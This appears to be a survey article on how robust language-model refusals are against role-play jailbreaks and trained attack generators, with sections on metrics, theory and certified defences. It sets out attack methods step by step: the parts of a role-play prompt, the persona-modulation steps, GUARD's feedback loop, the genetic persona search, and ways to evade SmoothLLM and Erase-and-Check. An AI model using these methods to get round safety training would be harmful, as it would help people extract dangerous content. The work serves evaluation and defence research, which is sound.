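# Robustness of language model refusals against role-play and trained adversarial prompts

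## Refusals, jailbreaks and how robustness is reported

A large language model is a program that continues text. It assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), adds one token to the text and repeats the process. The models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude learned to do this from vast collections of text, some of it harmful, and they can reproduce what they learned. Developers therefore train them to decline certain requests, such as those for help with fraud or weapons. A refusal is a response that declines a request. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to answer a request it would otherwise refuse, and the target model is the model under attack.

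Some jailbreaks look like gibberish, but two kinds look like ordinary text. Role-play attacks frame the request as part of a character, story or scenario. The other kind comes from trained attack generators, which are language models trained to write jailbreaks against other models. Researchers who propose a defence usually report how often a few attacks got past it. If those attacks include neither of these two kinds, the defence may look stronger than it is.

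### Training a model to refuse

The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect prompts, write the response they want for each, and adjust the model's weights to make each token of that response more probable, given the prompt and the tokens before it. To teach refusal, they include some harmful prompts paired with short, polite refusals. These pairs can be a small share of the training data. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a paper on models that refuse too readily, cites earlier work in which refusals made up about 5% of the training pairs and the model then responded safely to about 95% of toxic prompts.

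The ordinary prompts in the training data also matter. *C-ΔΘ* (2026) reports results for six models trained only on harmful prompts paired with refusals, with roughly 700 pairs for each of five categories of harm. The models refused 93–100% of harmful requests, but also between 18.6% and 99.2% of harmless ones, depending on the model and the category. A model that refuses every request would resist every jailbreak but be useless, so a low jailbreak success rate means little without the refusal rate on harmless requests.

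Developers usually add preference training, in which the model writes several responses, people or another model rank them, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. The preferred response doesn't have to be a flat refusal. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes a method OpenAI used to train GPT-5, in which the reward rises with helpfulness and falls with the severity of any unsafe content. A model trained this way may answer the harmless part of a doubtful request or suggest a safer alternative, so whether it refused is a separate question from whether it gave harmful content.

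### Attacks, defences and access

*SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes every jailbreak as an attacker transforming a harmful request and sending the result to the target model. The attack succeeds if the response fulfils the original request. A judge (a person, a rule or another model) decides whether it does.

Attacks differ in how they find the transformation. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, introduced Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which appends an adversarial suffix, 20 tokens long in their experiments, to the unchanged request. GCG uses the model's gradients (which show how a small change to the input would alter the output) to find promising replacement tokens, tests a batch of them and keeps the best. It repeats this for 500 steps to make the response more likely to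 open with an affirmative phrase. Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, introduced PAIR, which uses a second language model as the attacker. This model writes a prompt and revises it based on the target model's response and a judge's score, with at most 90 prompts per request.

Role-play attacks need no algorithm. The best known is DAN ("Do Anything Now"), which spread on social media after the release of ChatGPT. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) describes it as a dense set of instructions for playing a character. Trained attack generators automate the writing, as PAIR does, but they also update the attacker model's weights. Paulus, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2024) trained an early one, AdvPrompter, for about 16 hours against each of several mid-sized models. It could then write a new suffix in one or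 two seconds, while GCG took at least 20 minutes.

These families overlap. Chao and colleagues wrote three sets of instructions for PAIR's attacker model, and one of them asks for role-playing. A defence tested against PAIR has therefore been tested against some role-play, even if the results don't list a role-play attack.

Defences act at different points between the user and the answer:

- An operator can add safety instructions to the system prompt, the text that the model receives ahead of the user's.
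- Filters check the input before it reaches the model, or the output before it reaches the user. Many are classifiers. A simpler kind blocks text with high perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is to a language model.
- Perturb-and-vote wrappers, such as SmoothLLM, make several randomly altered copies of a prompt, run the model on each and follow the majority. This multiplies the cost of every answer.
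- Further training changes the model's weights, often with jailbreaks among the training prompts.
- Edits to internal states alter the numbers that the model computes on the way to a response. *ALTSTEER* (2026) uses such edits to keep refusals in place while adding explanations and safe alternatives.

Some work falls into more than one of these categories. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) trains a model to refuse even while the researchers remove the internal directions its refusals had depended on.

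A defence can stop one family of attacks and miss another. When Paulus and colleagues attacked Vicuna-7B, an open chatbot model, GCG's suffixes had a perplexity above 90,000, while AdvPrompter's had a perplexity of 12. If a filter catches every GCG suffix because of its high perplexity, that is no evidence that it would catch AdvPrompter's.

The attacker's access to the model also matters. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, distinguish three levels of access. With white-box access, the attacker has the model's weights, internal states and gradients. At the middle level, which Paulus and colleagues call grey-box, the attacker sees token probabilities but not gradients. With black-box access, the attacker sees only the model's text output. GCG needs white-box access and AdvPrompter's training needs grey-box access, while PAIR and hand-written role-play need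 only black-box access.

In a transfer attack, an attacker who lacks the necessary access to a closed model prepares the attack on an open model and then uses it on the closed one. Zou and colleagues optimised suffixes on open models and used them to overcome refusals on 86.6% of requests to GPT-3.5, 46.9% to GPT-4 and 2.1% to Claude 2. They counted an attack on a request as successful if any of their suffixes worked.

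An adaptive attack is designed or optimised against the particular defence under test, while a fixed attack, such as a stored list of old jailbreaks, is prepared without regard to that defence. Nasr and colleagues argue that only tests with strong adaptive attacks can support a claim of robustness.

### Request sets and metrics

Two collections of harmful requests recur in this literature. Zou and colleagues built AdvBench, which has 500 harmful strings for the model to reproduce exactly and about 500 harmful instructions for it to follow (the version that Paulus and colleagues used has 520). Most later studies of jailbreaks use only the instructions. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) has 510 behaviours, 400 in text and 110 involving images, and sets 100 aside for development so that nobody tunes an attack or a defence on the other 410. A hundred of the text behaviours come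 with a passage of context that makes the request specific. One member of the HarmBench team spent ten minutes with Google on a sample of 20 requests from each source, and found answers for half of the AdvBench sample but for none of these contextual behaviours. *Before Retrieval Begins* (October 2026), a study of models that use tools, still uses HarmBench, training refusals on 80 of its behaviours and testing on 296 others.

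The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the fraction of attempts that the judge counts as having produced the harmful content. ASR@k counts an attack on a request as successful if any of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k. For p = 1%, this is about 10% after ten attempts and 98% after 392.

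The last figure comes from a real comparison. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined a paper that reported 89% for its own attack and 31% for GCG, and found that it had counted successes over 392 responses per request for its own attack but only one for GCG. They also gave 160 supposedly harmful requests to Llama 2 7B Chat, an open model, without a jailbreak. When they sampled 50 responses to each at a high randomness setting, 83% of the requests produced at least one apparent success. The study that supplied the requests had reported 31% for a single try and 88% for the best of its 17 jailbreak methods. Some of the requests were hardly harmful (one asked for tips on dating apps), which inflates all three numbers, but repetition still clearly raises the ASR, so an ASR reported without its k is close to meaningless.

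Refusal rate is the share of responses that decline the request. Some responses are neither refusals nor successful attacks, so the refusal rate and the ASR need not add up to 100%. Wei and colleagues labelled outputs by hand as refusals, on-topic answers (successful attacks) or unclear. When they encoded requests in ROT13, a cipher that shifts each letter by 13 places, Claude v1.3 refused 6% of them and gave an on-topic answer to 3%. The other 91% of responses were unclear, mostly because the model could not read the cipher. A reader given only the refusal rate would think the model had almost no defences, while one given only the ASR would think it very safe.

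The way refusals are counted adds to the gap. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) includes a quick check that counts a response as a refusal if it contains any of 22 phrases, such as "sorry" or "illegal". Paulus and colleagues found that their own phrase list had marked a response as a failed attack even though it apologised and then gave the harmful content.

### The maximum over attacks

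An attacker who can choose between attacks will use whichever works. Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, applied this to image classifiers, where researchers had been testing defences against deliberately altered pictures for years. Papers reported error rates under different attacks, and readers took several low rates as a sign of strength. Goodfellow gave an invented example with error rates of 3%, 11% and 99%. The 99% alone shows that the defence has failed, regardless of the other two rates.

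The same reasoning applies to refusals. Suppose a defence has an ASR of 2% under attack A, 4% under attack B and 60% under attack C, with the same requests, judge and number of attempts.

| Attacks in the report | A | B | C | Average | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 2% | 4% | 60% | 22% | 60% |
| Without C | 2% | 4% | – | 3% | 4% |
| Without A | – | 4% | 60% | 32% | 60% |

Dropping an attack can only lower the maximum or leave it unchanged. The average falls from 22% to 3% without C but rises to 32% without A. Mazeika and colleagues rank both models and attacks by average ASR, and a model's place in such a ranking depends partly on how many weak attacks the list contains. They also report that no model in their comparison withstood every attack, which cannot be seen from an average.

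Even the maximum of the row can understate an attacker's success, because different attacks may break different requests. With 100 requests, C breaks 60. An attacker with all three attacks still breaks only 60 if A and B break only requests that C also breaks, but breaks 66 if the three sets do not overlap. Without C, the range is 4 to 6. Goodfellow therefore recommends taking the best attack for each example and then averaging. In the extreme case, n attacks each break a different one of n examples, so each attack scores 1/n, while an attacker who can choose among them succeeds on every example. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini et al., 2019) gives the same advice but adds that, in practice, the success rate of the single most successful attack is often close to the per-example figure.

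Both figures are lower bounds. A successful attack proves that the model can fail on that request, but an untried attack might succeed where the tested ones did not. For example, Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, ran a standard set of four attacks on more than 50 image classifiers from 35 papers, and in all but two cases measured lower robustness than the original papers had reported.

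The argument holds only if the attacks follow the same rules about what the attacker may see and do, and if an attacker can try several attacks to see which one works. On the first condition, a suffix that requires the model's weights does not count against a service that keeps its weights secret, unless the suffix transfers from another model. On the second, Goodfellow notes that a service may ban accounts that probe it. Role-play easily meets both conditions for a public chatbot, since it needs only the chat window and often works on the first try. A trained attack generator may need more access during training, but anyone can send the plain-text prompts it writes.

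Leaving out an attack can therefore lower the maximum ASR but never raise it, and the size of the drop varies. When Wei and colleagues tested attacks on 32 harmful requests, the strongest single attacks on GPT-3.5 Turbo were role-play prompts, with an ASR of 97%. Without role-play, the highest figure would have been 69%. The maximum was 94% on GPT-4 and 84% on Claude v1.3, but in both cases it came from a combination of other techniques, so leaving out role-play would not have changed it. The effect of omitting role-play or trained attack generators from a defence test has to be measured, and it can differ between models and between defences.

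## Theory: when refusals and certified defences can be expected to fail

Theory offers some guidance on where to look for failures. It covers how prompts can bring out bad behaviour, why safety training leaves gaps, what certified defences actually guarantee, and how an attacker's chances grow with repeated attempts.

### Models as mixtures of good and bad behaviour

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a language model as a blend of two sources of text. One source, P₋, behaves badly and has weight α. The other, P₊, behaves well and has weight 1 − α. The model's probability for any text is then

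P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

A scoring function rates each sentence from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) on a single behaviour, such as politeness. In this picture safety training makes α small. The theorem shows that a small α does not protect the model if three conditions hold:

- α is greater than zero.
- The average score of P₋ is at most γ, a negative number, whatever prompt comes first.
- The sources stay distinguishable. In text sampled from P₋, the logarithm of each new sentence's probability under P₋ exceeds that under P₊ by more than β on average, however long the text already is.

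For any ε above zero, there is then a prompt that brings the whole model's average score below γ + ε. A prompt of this many sentences is enough:

(log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4) / β

The prompt is evidence about which source is producing the text, and it shifts the weights by Bayes' rule. Suppose that α is 0.1% and that each sentence of the prompt is ten times as probable under P₋ as under P₊. Each sentence then multiplies the odds of P₋ by ten.

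| Sentences in the prompt | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of P₋ | 0.1% | 1% | 9% | 50% | 91% | 99% |

With these numbers and ε = 0.1, the formula gives 4.6, so five sentences are enough. If training cut α to one in a million, the attacker would need only three more.

The usual safeguards force the attacker to write a longer prompt of this kind but do not rule it out. Under some further conditions, safety instructions in the system prompt increase the length needed roughly in proportion to their own length. If the operator samples n responses and returns the best-behaved one, the attacker needs log n / β more sentences, which is two in the example when n is 100. In a conversation, the model's own well-behaved replies count as evidence for P₊, so the attacker has to write more text in total.

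Wolf and colleagues interpret persona jailbreaks of ChatGPT as instances of the theorem. A role-play prompt could shift the weights if it resembles text from P₋. But the proof samples its prompt from P₋ itself, which yields a series of sentences showing bad behaviour, not an instruction to play a character.

They also had no way to extract the two sources from a real model, so they fine-tuned a copy of Llama 2 13B Chat to be disagreeable as a stand-in for P₋, then fed its sentences to the original model. Their fitted curve put the tipping point at about three sentences, close to where the original model's behaviour changed, and a default safety prompt delayed the change by about one sentence. This supports the mechanism for disagreeable opinions. It is weaker evidence about harmful requests, especially because the theorem covers only the next sentence and a useful harmful answer may need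 many.

The mixture is a weak assumption, since any distribution can be split into a worse-behaved and a better-behaved part. The other conditions are much stronger. For example, a model that produces a harmful sentence 0.1% of the time, regardless of what came before, sometimes behaves badly, but no prompt makes it worse. This model cannot contain a suitable P₋, because a component that stays bad after every prompt would produce long runs of harmful sentences fairly often. The model produces a run of n harmful sentences with probability only 0.001^n, which for large n is too small to be consistent with any fixed α above zero.

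Real models, unlike this one, respond to context, but safety training can weaken the link between a bad context and a bad continuation by including villainous prompts followed by refusals. A non-zero chance of bad behaviour is therefore not enough for the theorem to apply. Whether real models contain anything like separate personas has to be tested by measuring their internal states.

### Why safety training leaves gaps

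Wei and colleagues offer a less formal explanation in two parts. The first is competing objectives. Developers train a model to predict text, follow instructions and be safe, and an attacker can write a prompt that makes these aims conflict. For example, the prompt may ask the model to begin its answer by cheerfully agreeing. The model has learned to follow harmless instructions like this one, and once it has written the opening, a refusal is an unlikely continuation.

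To test this, they changed the details that should matter. Asking GPT-4 for an agreeable opening worked on 22% of their 32 harmful requests, but asking it to open with "Hello!" worked on only 6%. Rules against typical refusal phrases worked on 25%, while reversing those rules worked on none. In their account, DAN combines both pressures because it gives instructions for playing a character and also requires each answer to begin with the character's name.

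The conflict may be hard to remove through training. The training objective for InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model whose method GPT-4 builds on, included a penalty for moving too far from the original model and a term for predicting ordinary text. Safety was therefore one of several aims, and training a larger model in the same way would involve the same trade-off.

The other part is mismatched generalisation. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model can understand requests in forms it never learned to refuse. Wei and colleagues tested this with Base64, a standard way of encoding data as letters and digits. GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly could not read the encoded requests, and the attack succeeded on 3% of them. GPT-4 could read them, so the attack succeeded more often, on 34%. A filter that cannot read Base64 also cannot flag a request written in it. Wei and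 colleagues conclude that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect.

If safety training generalises narrowly, combining techniques should move a prompt further from anything the model learned to refuse. The results for Claude v1.3 fit this. Of the 32 requests, the agreeable opening broke none, the rules against refusal phrases broke 5, and Base64 broke 12. All three together broke 21, including at least four that no single technique had broken. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) bases its attacks on the same idea, combining techniques that a model can resist one at a time.

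Neither part of the explanation implies that role-play must work. AIM, the strongest role-play prompt in the comparison, succeeded on 75% of requests to GPT-4 but on none to Claude v1.3. There is some evidence that Anthropic had trained Claude against harmful role-play, and Claude refused even a harmless request placed in the AIM prompt. Other attacks still succeeded against Claude, as one would expect if the training had covered only one kind of input.

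The hypothesis is also hard to refute, because almost any successful jailbreak can be attributed to one of the two causes after the fact. Wei and colleagues had no access to the training of the models they tested, and they describe their confirmation as indirect. Two years later, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still described the specific reasons for these failures as insufficiently understood.

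### What the SmoothLLM certificate guarantees

A certificate is a proof that a defence resists every attack of a specified kind, including attacks that nobody has tried. *SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) gives one for a wrapper that replaces randomly selected characters in each of N copies of the prompt. A judge labels each response as jailbroken or safe, and the majority label wins, with a tie counting as safe.

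The certificate assumes that the prompt consists of a harmful request followed by an adversarial suffix, and that the suffix is k-unstable: the jailbreak fails exactly when k or more of the suffix's characters change. Let s be the probability that a single altered copy is safe. The defence holds if at least half the copies are safe, which has the probability

Σ C(N, t) · s^t · (1 − s)^(N − t), summed from t = ⌈N/2⌉ to N

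Here C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. To find s, take a prompt of m characters, of which the last m_S are the suffix, and let M be the number of characters replaced in each copy. If every replacement differs from the original character, s is the probability that at least k of the M positions fall in the suffix:

s = Σ C(m_S, i) · C(m − m_S, M − i) / C(m, M), summed from i = k to the smaller of M and m_S

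(Robey and colleagues print C(M, i) as the first factor, apparently by mistake. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, give the form above.)

For example, suppose the last 10 characters of a 20-character prompt are the suffix, and SmoothLLM makes five copies and replaces four characters in each. Of the 4,845 ways to choose the four positions, 3,435 put at least two in the suffix, so s is 71% if k is 2. The probabilities of exactly three, four and five safe copies are 30.2%, 36.8% and 17.9%, so the defence holds 84.9% of the time.

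| k | One copy is safe | The vote of five is safe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96% | 99.9% |
| 2 | 71% | 85% |
| 3 | 29% | 15% |
| 4 | 4% | 0.1% |

Voting amplifies whichever outcome is more likely for a single copy, so it helps against a fragile suffix but makes an attack more likely to succeed if its suffix usually survives the changes. If k is greater than four, the certificate does not apply, because SmoothLLM never changes enough characters.

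Real suffixes are not strictly k-unstable. When Kumarappan and Mehrotra altered GCG and PAIR prompts for two 7-billion-parameter models, the attack success rate fell gradually as they changed more characters, but did not drop to zero. They therefore allow an altered copy to succeed with probability up to ε even after k changes. This multiplies the guaranteed value of s by 1 − ε. In the example with k = 2, an ε of 5% lowers the guarantee from 85% to 80%. The revised certificate is more realistic, but it requires measuring k and ε for each model and attack, and it assumes the attacker does not adapt to the defence.

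### What the Erase-and-Check certificate guarantees

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) uses a filter that labels text as harmful or safe. The simplest form of its Erase-and-Check procedure runs the filter on the whole prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, its last two, and so on up to d tokens. It rejects the prompt if the filter flags any version as harmful.

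If an attacker adds a suffix of at most d tokens to a harmful prompt, one of the shortened versions that Erase-and-Check checks is the original prompt. This proves that Erase-and-Check detects harmful prompts with such suffixes at least as often as its filter detects the same prompts without them. Kumar and colleagues could therefore certify the defence by measuring the filter on prompts without suffixes, without running an attack. A filter based on Llama 2 caught 92% of the 520 AdvBench instructions, and a smaller classifier trained for the task caught all of a 120-prompt test set.

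The proof holds whether the suffix is gibberish or fluent English. It therefore covers a trained attack generator such as AdvPrompter, which appends text to an unchanged request, as long as the added text is at most d tokens.

The procedure can also handle text added elsewhere in the prompt, but this takes far more runs of the filter. For a 100-token prompt, checking for a suffix of up to 20 tokens takes 21 runs, while checking for up to six added tokens scattered anywhere takes about 1.3 billion.

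### When the attack is the whole prompt

Both certificates assume that a prompt has a harmful core and an adversarial part that the defence can remove or damage. Many role-play attacks can't be divided this way. In a story where a retired expert teaches an apprentice [forbidden task], for example, the characters' situation implies the request, but no sentence states it.

The Erase-and-Check theorem gives no guarantee in this case for any value of d, because no shortened version of the story equals a plain harmful request. If the attacker instead puts a story in front of an unchanged request, the more general form of the procedure could remove the story, provided that d is at least as large as the story's length.

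The entire story could be treated as the suffix in SmoothLLM, but k would then be the number of typing errors needed to destroy the story's meaning. People and language models can read text with many errors, and noise strong enough to make the story unintelligible would do the same to ordinary requests. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) traces the problem to the same condition: the certificates hold only if the attack is confined to a limited part of the text. The paper also measures how these wrappers fail on six open models.

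An attacker can also avoid the guarantee by disguising the request. In *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models*, Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2023) replaced the suspicious words of an instruction with generic ones and used an optimised suffix to steer the model back to the harmful topic. Erase-and-Check's filter flagged neither part. The theorem still holds, but it covers only harmful prompts that the filter can recognise.

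The attack may still fail without a guarantee, since the filter might flag the story as a whole or the model might refuse it. The certificate provides no information about whether either will happen.

### Repeated attempts

An attacker who fails once can try again. In Best-of-N jailbreaking, the attacker sends many random variations of a harmful request and needs only one to work. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, models this with an analogy from physics, in which each attempt has to cross a barrier. One part of the barrier, A, depends on the request. The other, H, varies at random between variations. If T is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's output is, a single response is harmful with probability

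p = exp(−A − H/T)

An attack that tries N variations of a request and samples M responses to each fails only if every response is safe. If p is the probability that a response to a given variation is unsafe, the probability that the attack fails is the average of (1 − p)^M over the possible variations, raised to the power N. Subtracting this from 1 and averaging over the requests gives the attack success rate.

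The average success rate for one attempt is a poor guide to what many attempts will achieve, because some requests are much harder to break than others. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability p = 10% on half the requests and p = 0.01% on the other half. The average is about 5%, and if every request had that value, 100 attempts would break 99% of them. With the split, 100 attempts break nearly all of the easy half but only 1% of the hard half, or about 50% overall.

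Earlier studies fitted power laws to how attack success grows with the number of attempts, which would let a developer predict the results of many attempts from a short test. In Biroli's model the exponent keeps changing, so extrapolating from a fixed power law gives wrong predictions. Biroli fitted the model to 400 AdvBench requests with up to 100 variations each, then predicted the share of requests for which no attack would have succeeded after up to 10,000 variations. For two Qwen models, the predictions were off by a factor of about 1.2, compared with 1.7 and 1.9 for a competing statistical model.

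These predictions take the judge's labels as given. One automated judge flagged 4.4% of a set of responses and another flagged 0.3% of the same set. A human check found that 14% of the responses flagged by the first judge contained harmful content. Biroli's model predicted well with either judge's labels, but the success rates depended heavily on which judge was used.

The model also assumes that the variations are independent, which excludes GCG and PAIR because they use the result of one attempt to plan the next. Repeated samples from a trained attack generator with fixed weights would be independent, but Biroli tested only random noise, applied either to characters or to the language model's internal representation of the prompt, on open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters.

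Every barrier in the model is finite, so with unlimited attempts the refusal of any request would eventually fail. Wolf and colleagues' theorem likewise shows that, under its conditions, a successful prompt exists, but not that an attacker will find it. The certificates guarantee safety only against attacks of a particular form. How often role-play and trained attack generators succeed against a given model or defence is an empirical question.

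## Role-play attacks: hand-written characters and automatic persona search

Users wrote the first role-play attacks by hand, and researchers later built systems that write the characters automatically. The best-known hand-written prompts had largely stopped working on ChatGPT by the end of 2023, so they now matter mainly as history and as source material for the automatic methods.

### Prompts collected from users

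In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 15,140 prompts shared on Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing websites and in open datasets between December 2022 and December 2023. They classed 1,405 of these as jailbreaks, mostly based on users' tags. Most of the 803 accounts that posted jailbreaks did so only once, but 28 kept working on theirs for more than 100 days.

Grouped by similar wording, the jailbreaks form 131 families, 11 of which have nine or more members. The earliest large family contains DAN and its close variants, which repeatedly tell ChatGPT that it is a character exempt from its usual rules. Some versions add a game in which the character loses tokens for every refusal. Later families add a pretend developer mode, a second character who contradicts the first one's polite answers, or a fictional world in which the whole exchange takes place. Although not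 every prompt in the corpus is role-play, most of the jailbreaks resemble harmless prompts that ask ChatGPT to play a character in a game or story, which makes them hard to filter by meaning alone.

Shen and colleagues measured how well the prompts worked by combining five from each of the 11 large families with 390 questions on 13 topics restricted by OpenAI's usage policy. They tested every combination five times on each of six models.

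| Model | ASR without a jailbreak | Average ASR of the 55 prompts | ASR of the best prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% |
| GPT-4 | 44.2% | 68.5% | 99.9% |
| PaLM 2 | 52.8% | 55.5% | 91.0% |
| ChatGLM | 59.7% | 68.1% | 97.3% |
| Vicuna | 47.7% | 65.6% | 95.0% |
| Dolly | 85.7% | 87.0% | 93.9% |

The first column is high because the topics include legal advice, financial advice and political lobbying, which most models discussed freely. GPT-3.5 answered 96.7% of the lobbying questions without a jailbreak and 89.6% with one, partly because it declined the task as outside the role when playing some characters. The effect of jailbreaks is clearer on questions about illegal activity, where GPT-3.5 answered 5.3% without a jailbreak, 51.7% with the average jailbreak and all of them with the best one.

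The average ASR fell from 67.1% for the June version of GPT-3.5 to 10.3% for the version OpenAI released in November 2023, though the best prompt still reached 47.7%. The ASR without a jailbreak stayed at about 41%, and the new version refused even to add 1 and 1 when the sum came inside one of the blocked prompts. OpenAI had apparently added a safeguard that detected the prompts themselves, whatever the request. Random typos in 10% of the words were enough to raise the best prompt's ASR to 85.7%, so a test that used only the original prompts would have made the safeguard look much stronger than it was.

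### The parts of a role-play prompt

Jin, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *GUARD*, sorted the sentences of 78 prompts from the website Jailbreak Chat into eight types. The sentences describe a character, set rules for it or fix the format of its answers. Many prompts also set all of this within a scenario, such as a game or a story. The table illustrates these four parts with a harmless character.

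| Part | What it contains | Harmless example |
|---|---|---|
| Character | A name, an identity and a list of abilities, often with samples | You are Marta, a ship's cook who can make a meal from anything. |
| Scenario | The situation that gives the character a reason to speak | The crew comes to the galley and asks for supper. |
| Rules | What the character must do or may not say, and a reminder for when the model drops the role | Marta always suggests a dish. If you forget the part, I will ring the bell. |
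| Output format | The layout of the answer or its opening words | Start every answer with "Marta:". |

In a jailbreak, the harmful request is then the next line of the scene. The rules and the output format work against a refusal in the same way as the banned phrases and fixed openings that Wei and colleagues tested separately. Finding out which part makes a model comply takes experiments that add or remove one part at a time.

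### Persona modulation

DAN is a general-purpose character. Shah, Feuillade–Montixi and colleagues (2023) instead fitted the character to the request, a method they describe in *Scalable and Transferable Black-Box Jailbreaks for Language Models via Persona Modulation*. It has four steps:

1. Choose a category of harm, such as disinformation.
2. Write an instruction that belongs to the category.
3. Choose a persona that would willingly follow the instruction, such as an aggressive propagandist.
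4. Write a prompt that gets the target model to adopt the persona, which it may at first decline to do.

Doing this by hand took between one and four hours per attack. In the automated version, the attacker writes a single prompt that gets GPT-4 to act as a research assistant and carry out steps 2 to 4. For each of 43 categories, GPT-4 wrote one instruction, five personas and three prompts per persona. Each target model answered every prompt three times, which gave 1,935 responses per model. Each category required less than $3 and ten minutes.

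| Target model | Harmful responses without a persona | Harmful responses with a persona |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.23% | 42.48% |
| Claude 2 | 1.40% | 61.03% |
| Vicuna-33B | 0.23% | 35.92% |

GPT-4 also judged whether responses were harmful. In a check against 300 hand-labelled responses, 91% of those it labelled harmful were harmful, but it missed about a third of the harmful ones. If the same error rates apply to the GPT-4 row, the true rate of harmful responses is closer to 60% than to 42%.

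Shah and colleagues describe the instructions as ones that a model would decline by default, but some of the examples sound innocent, such as a question about the roles of men and women in society. A model without a persona can answer that question harmlessly, so a baseline near zero doesn't mean that it refused. In such cases the persona changed the opinions in the answer. The attack did best on xenophobia (96%), disinformation (83%) and sexism (81%), where the character's views are themselves the harmful content. For practical instructions, such as how to make drugs, the successful examples came from a semi-automated version that took 10 to 30 minutes, in which a person edited GPT-4's drafts and continued the conversation.

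Claude 2 did worst of the three models. In earlier tests, Zou and colleagues' transferred suffixes had rarely worked on it, and Wei and colleagues' strongest role-play prompt had never worked on the earlier Claude v1.3. The three tests used different requests and judges, so their rates aren't directly comparable. Still, a reader of only the two earlier results would have thought Claude nearly immune to both suffixes and role-play.

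### GUARD

Persona modulation writes each prompt once and does not revise it. GUARD adds feedback, using four language models with different jobs:

- The Translator turns a rule from official guidelines on trustworthy AI into questions that a model should refuse, and writes the refusal it expects.
- The Generator builds a scenario from fragments of the 78 old prompts. GUARD picks a fragment of each type, favouring common ones, and the Generator rewrites them as coherent text.
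- The Evaluator scores how similar the target model's response is to the expected refusal, from 0 to 1.
- The Optimizer suggests changes that would lower the score, such as deleting a mention of the developer's policies. The Generator then revises the scenario.

The loop ends when the similarity falls below 0.3, which counts as a success, or after ten rounds. By default, copies of the target model play all four parts.

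On 500 questions, GUARD succeeded 86.0% of the time against Vicuna-13B, 82.6% against LongChat-7B, 80.0% against Llama 2 7B and 78.6% against ChatGPT. PAIR, which also revises its prompts but has no library of old fragments, succeeded 84.2% of the time against Vicuna-13B and 60.6% against ChatGPT. GUARD also repaired 32 of 47 old prompts that no longer worked on ChatGPT.

Jin and colleagues then changed one component at a time. Replacing the Optimizer's advice with random synonyms lowered the success rate on ChatGPT from 78.6% to 47.8%. Drawing eight fragments at random, regardless of type, lowered it to 26.8%, because the fragments often contradicted or repeated each other. When GUARD still drew by type but stopped favouring common fragments, the rate was 75.2%. A complete and coherent set of fragments therefore mattered much more than the exact phrases.

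A second paper called *GUARD* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a later version that replaces the Translator with four roles that write and check the questions. The other three original roles still write the jailbreaks. This version succeeded 77.2% of the time against GPT-4, 70.8% against GPT-4o and 68.2% against Claude 3.7.

None of these figures is strictly an ASR. GUARD counts any response that doesn't resemble a refusal as a success, so a response in which the character changes the subject can pass. In a survey for the 2025 paper, people gave jailbroken responses from GPT-3.5 high scores for harm. This confirms that GUARD can produce harmful answers, but not that it does so 70% or 80% of the time.

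However, every attack in the comparison is measured the same way, so the differences between attacks are still informative. Jin and colleagues tested four defences on 300 questions for which the jailbreaks had always worked. One defence rewords the prompt, and the others add safety reminders, examples or an instruction to put safety first. GCG's success rate dropped to between 7% and 24%, depending on the model and the defence, while GUARD's stayed between 68% and 91%. The gap was widest for the rewording defence on Llama 2 7B, which would have seemed effective if tested only against GCG, since GCG succeeded 6.7% of the time and GUARD 87.3%.

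### Genetic persona search

In the attacks described so far, the character and the pressure to comply come in the same prompt. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) separated them in *Enhancing Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs via Persona Prompts*. Their personas describe a personality and a way of speaking, and are not tied to any particular harmful request. To find personas that reduce refusals, they used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and varies candidates and keeps the best.

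The search starts from descriptions of 35 characters from novels and films. GPT-4o removes their names, looks and backgrounds, leaving a paragraph on each personality. Every generation then has three stages:

1. **Crossover.** The algorithm draws five random pairs of personas, and a language model blends each pair into a new one. In one example, a gracious noble and a streetwise joker become an elegant character with street sense.
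2. **Mutation.** The algorithm draws five personas at random, and a language model rewords, expands or shortens each. It always shortens those over 100 words and expands those under 10.
3. **Selection.** Each of the ten new personas goes into the target model's system prompt, followed by 200 harmful requests in turn. A classifier counts the refusals. Of the 45 personas now available, the 35 with the lowest refusal rates survive.

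The search ran for 40 generations in 4.5 hours and created 400 new personas, which meant about 80,000 queries to the target model. It progressed more slowly with crossover or mutation alone than with both. Starting with a varied set of personas helped more than starting with a set that had low refusal rates.

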